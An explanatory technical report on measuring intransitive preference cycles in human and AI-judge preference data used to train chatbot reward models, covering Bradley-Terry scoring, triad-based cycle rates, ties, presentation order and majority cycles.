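# Measuring intransitive preferences in language-model preference data

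## How preference data are collected and what a cycle is

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgements of which of two answers is better. The people who make these judgements, called annotators, sometimes prefer answer A to answer B, B to a third answer C, and C to A. These preferences are intransitive, and no ranking of the three answers fits them.

Take a question that a chatbot might well receive: is it safe to take ibuprofen for a headache while on lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure? Answer A is the most accurate. It explains that ibuprofen can blunt the effect of lisinopril and that the two together can strain the kidneys, more so in older people and in anyone who also takes a diuretic. Answer B is the clearest, four short sentences with the advice in the first, but it leaves out the diuretics and the kidneys. Answer C is the most reassuring. It opens by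 telling the user that a single tablet is unlikely to harm most people, and then takes a while to reach the exceptions. Suppose an annotator would grade the three answers like this, with 3 as the best grade:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Answer C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose also that she decides each pair on the quality where the two answers differ most. A beats B by two grades on accuracy, and they differ by only one grade on everything else, so she picks A. B and C differ most on clarity, where B is better, so she picks B. C and A differ most on reassurance, where C is better, so she picks C. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a cycle. The cycle depends on how she compares the answers as well as on the grades, since all three would have tied at six if she had added up their grades.

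Philosophers have long known this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates it with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each of which wins one comparison on the colour of a single ball. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) shows that two qualities are enough to produce a cycle. In its example, an employer thinks intelligence far more important than experience but does not quite trust the intelligence test. The employer therefore chooses the applicant with the higher score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants have scores of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on intelligence.

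Tversky then offered students repeated choices between gambles he had designed to prompt the use of such a rule, and several of them made cyclic choices. When he explained transitivity to them, the students were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it. Asking annotators whether they are consistent is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their consistency.

### From two answers to one score

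An annotator usually reads a prompt, which is the user's message and any earlier conversation, and marks the better of two responses. This report calls each such judgement a comparison. The preferred response may still be wrong. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit easily into statistical models of choice, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

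*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA ran the procedure on a large scale. For each prompt, two different language models wrote one response each. Three to five annotators then independently compared the responses on a six-step scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could also reject both responses. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. For each pair, the team kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, discarded the pair if those three still differed widely, and otherwise averaged them. The resulting dataset has 40,476 samples, each with a prompt, two responses and the averaged judgement. Because no prompt has a third response, no annotator's judgements could form a cycle among responses to the same prompt.

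Developers usually discard the degrees of preference on such a scale before training. Lambert notes that even projects with an eight-point scale have reduced the answers to a choice between a chosen and a rejected response. In some other datasets, an annotator or a language model scores each response individually, and the developers build chosen-rejected pairs by comparing the scores. Pairs made from a single set of scores can never contain a cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. The same holds for pairs taken from one annotator's ranking. Measuring intransitive preferences therefore requires data in which people judged each pair separately.

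The comparisons then serve to train a reward model. This is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, the response's score. Later in training, the chatbot learns to produce responses that score highly. To get from choices to scores, developers mostly rely on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B, then

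P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log P(chosen beats rejected) for each comparison. Lambert's *Lecture 2* sets out this process step by step.

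No set of scores can favour all three choices of the annotator with the ibuprofen question. The formula gives a choice more than even odds only if the winner has the higher score, so:

1. Favouring all three choices requires rA > rB, rB > rC and rC > rA.
2. The first two inequalities give rA > rC, which contradicts the third.

Training fits these three comparisons best by giving A, B and C the same score. Each choice then has a probability of one half, and all three together have a probability of one in eight. The reward model therefore scores the answers as equally good, although the annotator had a definite preference in every pair.

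No formula can represent a cycle if it gives each response a single score and treats the higher score as the preferred one. Tversky states the general result that transitivity is necessary for any scale that places preferred options higher, and is also sufficient when the set of options is finite. In economics, May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that because utility requires transitivity, utility theory cannot reflect people's actual preferences in many economic situations, even approximately.

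### Triads, cycles and the comparison graph

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Testing this takes at least three responses to the same prompt. Three such responses form a triad, which is closed when one annotator has judged all three pairs. If ties are not allowed, the three judgements can come out in eight ways. Six correspond to the six possible rankings of the responses. The other two are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse.

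The choices must all come from one annotator, because pooled choices from several people can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. The cycle rate is the share of closed triads that are cycles, though some published figures use a different denominator.

The comparison graph for a prompt has a point for every response and a line between any two responses that somebody has compared. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, define it the same way for products, sports teams or anything else that people compare in pairs. For a prompt in NVIDIA's dataset, the graph has two points and one line. A closed triad is a triangle in which the same annotator made all three comparisons.

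Cycles can also be longer than three. An annotator might prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If that annotator has compared every pair, without ties, there is no need to search for these longer cycles separately, because each of them contains a cycle of three. To see why, look at the pair that cuts across the circle, A and C:

- If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle.
- If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle, since C beats D and D beats A.

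In a cycle of five or more responses, the same cut either produces a cycle of three immediately or leaves a cycle with one fewer response, so repeating it eventually produces a cycle of three. A complete set of comparisons with no cycle of three therefore has no cycles at all and amounts to a ranking, so counting cyclic triads is enough to detect intransitivity. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives the corresponding result that transitivity in every triplet guarantees a global ranking.

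Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If the annotator also chooses between A and C, or between B and D, either choice creates a cycle of three. If neither pair is compared, the four choices still form a cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce all four, but there is no closed triad (three items with every pair compared) to count. A dataset with missing pairs can therefore have a cycle rate of zero and still contain longer cycles.

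When the graph has no loops of any length, Singh and Davidov prove that their tests for cyclical structure cannot detect anything, because some set of scores always reproduces the graph's comparisons exactly. Suppose the annotator had judged only A against B and B against C. A reward model would fit both choices by ranking A first and C last, and would predict that A beats C, even though the annotator would have chosen C. More generally, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when real preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to them on average. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so a pair that never appears, such as A and C in this example, has no weight.

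### Why the rate matters

Few people dispute that preferences about chatbot answers can be cyclic. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles among the known violations of the Bradley-Terry model and attributes them to different qualities dominating different comparisons, as happened with the ibuprofen answers. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert makes a similar point about reward models, which have to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else into a single number. But knowing that cycles are possible doesn't tell a developer how common they are, and the practical consequences are rather different if they affect one triad in five than if they affect one in five hundred.

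If cycles are common, single scores misrepresent a substantial part of what annotators want, and a model that can represent cycles may be worth the extra complexity. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model. It keeps the difference between two responses' scores and adds a second term, calculated from a list of numbers for each response, which allows it to favour all three choices in a cycle. The paper reports a gain of 1.23% over earlier approaches on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, using the small model Gemma-2B-it. The gain is modest, and the benchmark does not count cycles, so we would need a measured cycle rate to know how much cyclic preference there was to capture.

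The cycle rate does not capture every error a reward model makes. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, the formula fits poorly even though the preferences contain no cycle. A different formula could fix this while keeping one score per response, but it could not fit a cycle in the annotator's preferences.

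A recorded cycle may come from a mistake rather than from the annotator's preferences. An annotator who ranks A over B over C may click the wrong button when comparing A and C, which leaves the same three records as a sincere cycle. To deal with slips, a developer can pay for more careful work or for more judgements of each pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for some choices that go against the scores. More judgements of the same kind will not remove a sincere cycle. For that, the developer has to decide what "better" should mean, for instance whether a reassuring answer about ibuprofen may ever beat a more accurate one, or else ask about accuracy and tone separately.

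Instructions can reduce the number of criteria annotators use, which should leave less room for cycles. NVIDIA told annotators for an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), to concentrate on the substance of a response. When the team used a language model to classify the written justifications, only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors, such as similarity to the prompt. However, people's stated reasons are not always their actual reasons, and two substantive criteria were enough to produce a cycle for the employer in Tversky's example.

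## What a cycle rate counts

Researchers measure cycles in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same set of answers. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared every pair among 80 responses, which gave 82,160 closed triads. Of these, 639 (0.8%) were cycles. Among triads where two answers left a cycle possible, the third answer completed one 2.3% of the time. The share of response sets with at least one cycle is 100%, because there was only one set. The coefficient of consistency, an older measure on which 1 means no cycles, is 0.97.

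### Triads and chains

The simplest measure is the cycle rate, the share of closed triads that are cycles. An annotator who decides every comparison by flipping a coin produces each of a triad's eight possible outcomes equally often. Two of the eight are cycles, so the chance level is 25%, however many responses each prompt has.

If an annotator has judged every pair for a prompt, nobody needs to inspect the triads one by one. In a transitive triad exactly one response beats both of the others, and in a cycle none does. A response with s wins therefore comes top in s(s − 1)/2 triads. Adding these up over all n responses gives the number of transitive triads, and the rest are cycles:

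cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Suppose five responses have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. They form ten triads, of which 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 are transitive. The other two are cycles, so the cycle rate is 20%.

A cycle rate can also use a smaller denominator. Suppose an annotator has compared A with B and B with C. If B won once and lost once, the two answers form a chain, and the comparison of A with C decides whether there is a cycle. If B won both times or lost both times, no cycle is possible. The chain-based rate is the share of chains that close into a cycle. For the coin-flipper it is 50%, twice the rate for triads.

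The gap is wider for a more consistent annotator. Take 1,000 closed triads, 50 of which are cycles, and suppose that the labels A, B and C are random:

- All 50 cycles contain a chain through B, because every response in a cycle wins once and loses once.
- The 950 transitive triads contain a chain through B only when B is the middle response, which happens in about a third of them, or 317.

That makes 367 chains, of which 50 close into a cycle. The triad rate is 5% and the chain-based rate is 13.6%. In general, if c is the triad rate,

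chain-based rate = c / (c + (1 − c)/3)

When cycles are rare, this is almost three times c. Conversely, a chain-based rate q corresponds to a triad rate of q/(3 − 2q). Both formulas assume random labels. If a researcher always chooses the middle response as B, every triad contains a chain through B and the two rates are the same.

This matters for *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), which tested language models as judges of long answers to open-ended questions. It sorts triads into transitive, non-transitive and "not testable". In its example of a "not testable" triad, the judge prefers B to both A and C, and the paper considers the comparison of A with C irrelevant. The triad is transitive whichever way that comparison turns out, so a developer may be able to skip it, but the triad is still evidence of consistency and belongs in the denominator of a triad rate. Dropping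 such triads from the example above would remove 633 of the 1,000 and raise the rate from 5% to 13.6%, although the annotator's answers would be the same.

Jahan and colleagues do not specify which denominator they used, so their 4.7% figure for GPT-4o could mean either 4.7% of all triads or 4.7% of chains, which is equivalent to about 1.6% of triads.

### Prompts with at least one cycle

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines its Cycle Incidence Rate as the share of prompts for which the judge's choices contain a cycle of any length. This measure suits the paper's goal of turning all the comparisons for a prompt into one set of training rewards, because a single cycle prevents a consistent ranking.

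The cycle rate depends heavily on the number of responses per prompt, so that number is fixed at four. Four responses make six pairwise comparisons, which can come out in 64 ways. Only 24 of these are consistent rankings, and the rest contain a cycle. A judge that decided every comparison by coin flip would be expected to produce a cycle on 1 − 24/64 = 62.5% of prompts. With five responses, only 120 of 1,024 outcomes are rankings, and the expected rate rises to about 88%.

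A triad rate alone does not determine the incidence rate, because the same number of cycles may be spread over many prompts or concentrated in a few. With four responses per prompt and no ties, a prompt that has any cycles has one or two cyclic triads out of four. A triad rate of 5% could therefore mean that anywhere from 10% to 20% of prompts contain a cycle.

The two figures can be much further apart when there are more responses. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI judges compare eight summaries of each document, giving 56 triads per document. When the judges assessed coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triads were cycles, yet 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. Gupta and Kumar argue that the low average hides unreliable judgements on particular documents, and they recommend publishing the share of affected documents and the spread of rates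 between them. That is good advice for anyone deciding which documents need a second look. But 50% reflects less badly on the judges than it seems to, because a judge choosing at random would produce at least one cycle in 99.98% of documents with eight summaries.

### The coefficient of consistency

The oldest of these measures comes from Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*. It compares the number of cyclic triads with the largest number possible for n responses:

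coefficient = 1 − cycles / maximum

The maximum number of cyclic triads among n responses is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A coefficient of 1 means there are no cycles, and 0 means there are as many as possible. Five responses can have at most five cyclic triads, so an annotator with two has a coefficient of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

It is tempting to read a coefficient of 0.97 as 97% of triads being transitive, but for JEV the share was 99.2%. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the conversion:

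coefficient = 1 − k × c

where c is the triad rate and k is 4(n − 2)/(n + 1) for odd n and 4(n − 1)/(n + 2) for even n. The multiplier k is 1 for three responses, 2 for four or five, and 2.8 for eight, and it approaches 4 as n grows. A triad rate of 5% therefore gives a coefficient of 0.95 with three responses, 0.90 with four and 0.86 with eight.

Zero is not the chance level either. The averages for a coin-flipper are:

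| Responses per prompt | Triads that are cycles | Chains that close into a cycle | Prompts with a cycle | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 62.5% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 88% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 25% | 50% | 99.98% | 0.30 |

Only the first two measures have a chance level that stays the same as responses are added. Even these two measures may change with the choice of responses, because closely matched responses produce more cycles than clearly unequal ones. Pokharel and colleagues prove that if choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the responses' scores are evenly spaced, adding responses makes the triad rate approach zero, since most triads then contain responses with scores that are far apart. In their data, where language models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, the rate stayed roughly constant.

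Counting triads also gives some answers more weight than others. Suppose an annotator ranks eight responses perfectly except that the worst one beats the best. That answer creates six cycles, one with each response in between, and a triad rate of 11%. If the exception is instead between two neighbours in the ranking, the result is a slightly different ranking with no cycles. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting triads only by simplicity and convenience. Slater proposed counting the fewest answers that would have to be reversed to obtain a ranking, which is one in the first case and zero in the second. Triads remain the more practical unit for preference data, where annotators rarely judge every pair. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the rate among closed triads is still an unbiased estimate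 if the judged pairs are a random selection.

### Measures based on probabilities

All of these counts treat a choice as yes or no. An AI judge can also give the probability that it would choose each response, and *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) shows that ignoring these probabilities hides how strong a cycle is. Suppose the judge is certain to prefer A to B and B to C. A yes-or-no count records one cycle whether the probability that it prefers A to C is 0%, which makes the preferences clearly cyclic, or 49%, which means the judge is almost undecided about that pair.

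Their graded measure, Soft Non-Transitivity Deviation, works in three steps:

1. Convert each probability p into a difference between two scores, using the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse: difference = ln(p/(1 − p)).
2. Predict each pair from the other two. The difference between A and B, for example, should equal the difference between A and C minus the difference between B and C.
3. Compare the predicted probabilities with the judge's actual ones, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions (the Jensen-Shannon divergence), and average the result over the three pairs.

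The result is zero if the three probabilities fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. It can be above zero without any cycle, as in the earlier example where A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 75% of the time. A high score therefore shows that the Bradley-Terry formula fits badly, and cycles are only one possible reason.

Weak stochastic transitivity is a less demanding test, requiring only that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least half the time. The strong version requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The example with 73%, 73% and 75% passes both. In *JEV versus LLMs*, the weak version held in 98.4% of 11,841 ordered triples and the strong version in 80.2%.

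Applying any of these tests to people is expensive, because estimating a probability requires an annotator to judge each pair many times. Treating a single answer as 0% or 100% does not work for the graded measure, since the score differences become infinite.

### Ties and the order of presentation

If annotators can call a tie, the three comparisons among responses A, B and C have 27 possible outcomes. Thirteen of them fit a ranking that allows ties. Of the other fourteen, only two are cycles. The remaining twelve contain at least one tie, as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

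That pattern need not be a contradiction. If "tie" means "too close to call", A may be slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, while the gap between A and C is wide enough to notice. A single score per response can represent this. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, therefore count such triads separately. For six AI judges on two collections of texts, they report a cycle rate of 0.0%, while 3.6% to 29.3% of triads had two ties and one clear choice.

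Xu and colleagues count all fourteen patterns in a single rate, and they treat any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. On responses from three chatbots of similar strength, this rate is 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 20.9% for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo. Without the band for ties, the same judgements give 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the treatment of ties determines which judge looks more consistent. It also changes the chance level. An annotator who picks A, B or a tie at random produces one of the fourteen patterns 52% of the time, but a cycle only 7% of the time.

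In the Cycle Incidence Rate, a tie leaves two responses unconnected, so a judge that calls more ties has fewer chances to form a cycle. When Liu and colleagues told a judge to call a tie whenever it was in doubt, the rate was 2.3%, compared with 5.7% to 6.7% under three other sets of instructions, but the judge also picked the better response less often. If ties count as violations, the coefficient of consistency needs a new maximum for the number of inconsistent triads. With four responses, that maximum rises from two to four, according to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), and the original formula could then give −1.

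Ruling out ties makes cycles easier to count, but an annotator who sees no difference then has to guess, and guesses can form cycles. If ties are allowed, the clearest approach is to calculate the cycle rate from triads with three definite choices and report the number of triads with ties alongside it.

The order in which the two responses appear can create cycles or hide them. If an annotator always picks the first response on the screen, every triad is a cycle when the pairs appear as A and B, B and C, and C and A, but none is when the last pair appears as A and C. If the order is random, a quarter of triads are cycles, the same rate as coin flips would give. For human annotators, it makes sense to randomise the order and record it.

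Researchers can show an AI judge each pair in both orders and combine the answers. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's rate by 17% to 44% compared with random order, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices depended so much on position that its averages clustered around 50%, where they counted as ties and therefore often as violations. Brocai and Becker also treat a choice that flips with the order as a tie. These flips happen mainly in close comparisons. When JEV gave its choice a probability of 50% to 70%, swapping the order changed the winner in 11% of pairs, but above 95% it changed the winner in none of the 12,103 pairs.

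### What to report with a rate

To interpret a cycle rate, a reader needs to know the denominator, the number of responses per prompt, how the researchers handled ties and order, and the chance level under those rules. It also matters who answered, and whether the choices are one annotator's or a majority's. Researchers often combine several answers from an AI judge before they look for cycles. Jahan and colleagues, for example, asked each question three times and kept the majority answer. Taking the majority removes some accidental cycles, so the resulting rate is not directly comparable with the rate for a person who answered once.

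A complete report could be as short as this one, for an imaginary study: "For each of 500 prompts, one annotator compared all pairs among four responses, in random order and without ties. Of the 2,000 closed triads, 100 were cycles (5%; chance level 25%). The cycles occurred in 80 prompts (16%; chance level 62.5%)."

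## Why one comparison per pair hides individual cycles

An annotator with cyclic preferences can work on a preference dataset for months without the data revealing them. She may never see the pair that would complete a cycle, or other people may judge some of the three pairs. A cycle in her preferences can be detected only if she judges all three pairs in a triad herself. Adding the missing pairs to the dataset therefore doesn't help if different people judge them, and giving her more pairs helps only if they complete a triad.

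### When pairs are missing

Suppose an annotator has compared four responses in three pairs: A with B, B with C, and C with D. Whatever she answered, there is a set of scores that places the winner above the loser every time:

1. Give A a score of 0.
2. Give B one point more than A if B won their comparison, and one point less if it lost.
3. Score C from B in the same way, and then D from C.

If A beat B, B beat C and D beat C, the scores for A, B, C and D are 0, −1, −2 and −1. Other outcomes would give different scores, but the procedure would still work, because each new response has a line to only one response that already has a score, so its score has only one comparison to match. The same holds for any comparison graph without a closed loop, such as one in which a single response is compared with each of the others and no other comparisons are made. If the graph has separate pieces,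 each can start from its own zero.

Bradley-Terry scores can also match percentages exactly. If 80% of annotators chose A over B, scoring A ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39 points, above B gives A an 80% chance of being chosen.

A contradiction is possible only when a comparison closes a loop by joining two responses whose scores are already linked by earlier comparisons. In the example, A has 0 points and C has −2. If the annotator compares them and picks C, no set of scores can fit all her answers, because she also preferred A to B and B to C.

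A connected graph without loops is called a tree. The formula behind the tests by Singh and Davidov shows why they cannot detect anything on one. The tests apply to comparisons that record how much better one item is. They find the best-fitting scores and then add up what is left over:

misfit = Σ (number of comparisons of the pair) × (average observed difference − difference in scores)²

When the compared pairs form a tree, the scores fit every average exactly, so the misfit is zero however cyclic the preferences are on the pairs that nobody compared. More judgements of the same pairs don't help, because a thousand comparisons of A with B only make the average more precise, and the scores fit that average exactly too.

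In a connected graph with n responses and m compared pairs, the data can deviate from the scores in m − n + 1 independent ways. A triangle has three responses and three pairs, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The result is 0 for four responses linked by three pairs without a loop (3 − 4 + 1) and for a prompt with a single pair (1 − 2 + 1).

Choosing pairs at random rarely closes a triad. Four responses have six pairs, and there are 20 ways to choose three of those pairs. Only four of the 20 choices form a triad, and the other 16 are trees. A developer who pays for three random comparisons per prompt, all from the same annotator, therefore gets a closed triad on one prompt in five. With five responses per prompt, the share falls to 10 in 120, or 8%, and with eight it falls to 56 in 3,276, or less than 2%.

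### When different people judge each pair

Now suppose that no pair is missing. One hundred annotators compare A with B, another hundred compare B with C, and a third hundred compare C with A. The developer has 300 judgements but no closed triad, because nobody judged more than one pair. The preference percentages for the three pairs still put some limits on how many people would have produced a cycle if each had judged all three.

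Let a be the share who choose A over B, b the share who choose B over C, and c the share who choose C over A, with no ties. Let S = a + b + c. For any one person, count how many of these three choices she would make:

- A person with a ranking makes one or two of them. She cannot make all three, and she cannot reject all three.
- A person with the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" makes all three.
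- A person with the reverse cycle makes none.

S is the average of this count over the population. If everybody had a ranking, the average would have to lie between 1 and 2. An average above 2 is possible only if some people make all three choices. Each of them exceeds 2 by one, so they must make up at least S − 2 of the population. Likewise, an average below 1 requires at least 1 − S of the population to have the reverse cycle. Hence

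share with a cycle ≥ max(0, S − 2, 1 − S)

The upper limit comes from looking at who could belong to each group. Everyone with the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is included in a, in b and in c, so there cannot be more of them than the smallest of the three. Everyone with the reverse cycle is included in all three complements, so there cannot be more of them than the smallest complement:

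share with a cycle ≤ min(a, b, c) + min(1 − a, 1 − b, 1 − c)

The upper limit equals 1 minus the gap between the largest and smallest shares. Each limit is correct for some possible population, so the three percentages alone cannot give a narrower range.

| A over B | B over C | C over A | S | Fewest people with a cycle | Most people with a cycle | Majority's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
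| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 | 0% | 100% | Tied |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2.0 | 0% | 100% | Cycle |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.1 | 10% | 100% | Cycle |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 1.9 | 0% | 50% | Ranking A, B, C |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.1 | 10% | 40% | Ranking A, B, C |

When annotators split evenly on every pair, the percentages can't be used to tell whether any individual annotator has a cycle. Half the annotators might rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that nobody has a cycle. The percentages would be the same if half had one cycle and half had the reverse, so that everybody has one.

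A two-thirds majority on every pair is the pattern in the classic majority cycle, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose a third of annotators rank the ibuprofen answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's ranking is transitive.

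The same thing can happen within one person over time. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an adviser choosing where to meet a student. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each on 20 occasions out of 30. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearest meeting place, so on any given day her preferences are a ranking by distance.

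If the figure is 70% on every pair, some people must have the cycle. The smallest possible share is 10%, with 30% of people holding each of the three rankings above.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 30% prefer C to A. The majority ranking is A > B > C, so a developer who looked only at the majority would have no reason to suspect cycles. Yet half the annotators may have cyclic preferences: 30% prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, 20% have the reverse cycle, and the other 50% rank the answers A > B > C. A population without any cycles would produce the same figures if 60% ranked the answers A > B > C, 20% C > A > B, 10% B > C > A and 10% B > A > C.

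The last row comes from another adviser in the paper by Regenwetter and colleagues, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. This record looks more sensible than the first adviser's and satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but nobody who always chooses by some ranking could produce it, even if the ranking changes from day to day. With the same first two rates, such a person would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. This adviser's choices must therefore include some individual cycles even though the majority choices form a ranking, whereas a majority cycle can arise without any individual cycles.

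Regenwetter and colleagues express the condition as the triangle inequality. If P(A,B) is the share choosing A over B, it requires

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

Because P(A,C) is 1 − c, this is the same as S ≤ 2. Applying it to the three responses in the opposite order gives S ≥ 1. So the minimum share of people with cycles is the amount by which the percentages violate the triangle inequality. For up to five responses, forced choices fit some mixture of rankings if and only if every triad satisfies these inequalities. With six or more, the choices must also satisfy other conditions.

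Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that passing this test does not show that people are transitive. He imagines two people who each answer the same three questions 100 times. The first always answers according to one of three rankings, using each about equally often. The second gives the cycle 66 times and the reverse cycle 34 times. The first person's percentages on the three questions are 66, 67 and 67, and the second's are 66, 66 and 66. The two people are almost indistinguishable from these percentages alone, but easy to tell apart if each set of three answers is kept together.

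A less extreme example from Birnbaum has 200 sets of answers, with 79.5% choosing A over B, 60% B over C, and 59.5% C over A. These sum to S = 1.99, so they satisfy the triangle inequality, and the share of sets that are cycles could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. The full answers show that 82 of the 200 sets, or 41%, are cycles. Some of these could be slips, but someone who saw only the percentages would have no reason to suspect any cycles.

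The limits become useful when annotators nearly agree. If 95% prefer A to B, 95% prefer B to C and only 5% prefer C to A, at most 10% of them can have a cycle. Annotators are likely to agree this closely when one answer is plainly better than the next, which is also when we would least expect cycles.

These limits assume that the three groups of annotators are random samples from the same population. If nurses judge one pair and students another, the three percentages describe different people and need not be consistent with each other. With 100 judgements per pair and a 70% majority on each, sampling error gives S a margin of about ±0.16, so the true minimum could easily be zero. Distinguishing an S of 2.1 from 2 takes roughly 240 judgements of each pair, and NVIDIA collected only three to five.

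### How often majorities form cycles

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if annotators rank responses at random, the chance of at least one majority cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof divides the responses into small separate groups, each with the same fixed chance of containing a majority cycle. The chance that no group contains one therefore shrinks as the number of groups grows.

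With three annotators, a triad has a majority cycle only if their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse of all three. If annotators rank at random, that happens in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Thirty responses contain ten separate triads, so the chance of a majority cycle is at least 44%. Real annotators agree more than random ones do, so these figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary data.

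Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, offer a more realistic case. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, to train a separate scoring model for each quality. They then treated the five models as annotators with equal votes. No single model can have a cycle, because each gives every response a single score. Among 20 responses per prompt, the combined votes formed a cycle on 57% of prompts. This shows that cycles in combined judgements can be common even when individual cycles are impossible, although the share of prompts with a cycle is a poor guide to the rate per triad.

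If one of the three pairs is missing, the data can't show a majority cycle, and the reward model produces a winner. Pásztor and colleagues show that this winner can depend on which pair is missing. For the three equal groups with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, the reward model puts A first if the data lack the comparison of A with C. It puts B first if they lack A with B, and C first if they lack B with C. In all three cases the scores fit the available percentages perfectly.

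### Whether pooling can make up for sparse data

Hundreds of thousands of comparisons can together show that no set of scores fits, even without closed triads and with little data from each annotator. This works when the items form a connected graph with enough loops.

In chatbot arenas, where people compare anonymous answers from two chatbots, the items are the chatbots. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites an arena with 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per chatbot on average. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows that testing the Bradley-Terry formula does not require many comparisons of each pair. If every pair of n items has k comparisons, the smallest departure from the formula a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion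 to 1/√(nk). Doubling the number of items therefore reduces it as much as doubling the comparisons per pair. Their method requires the graph of compared pairs to be connected.

Singh and Davidov look for cyclical structure more directly. In one simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cyclic triads, their test detected the misfit 82% of the time, compared with 8% for a test that counted cyclic triads. They also tested nine seasons of American professional basketball and found misfit in every one.

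When each pair has at most one comparison, Singh and Davidov's tests for large, sparse graphs require the researcher to know in advance which items may be cyclic, because the other items are used to estimate the noise in the results. There must also be many triangles of compared pairs among the suspect items. In simulations with 30 to 200 items, including six suspects identified in advance, the test detected the cyclic structure in 42% to 55% of runs when half of all pairs had a comparison, and in 31% to 43% when a third did. These simulations used graded results, like the points margin in a basketball game. Singh and Davidov consider the corresponding tests for plain choices between two items not yet fully satisfactory.

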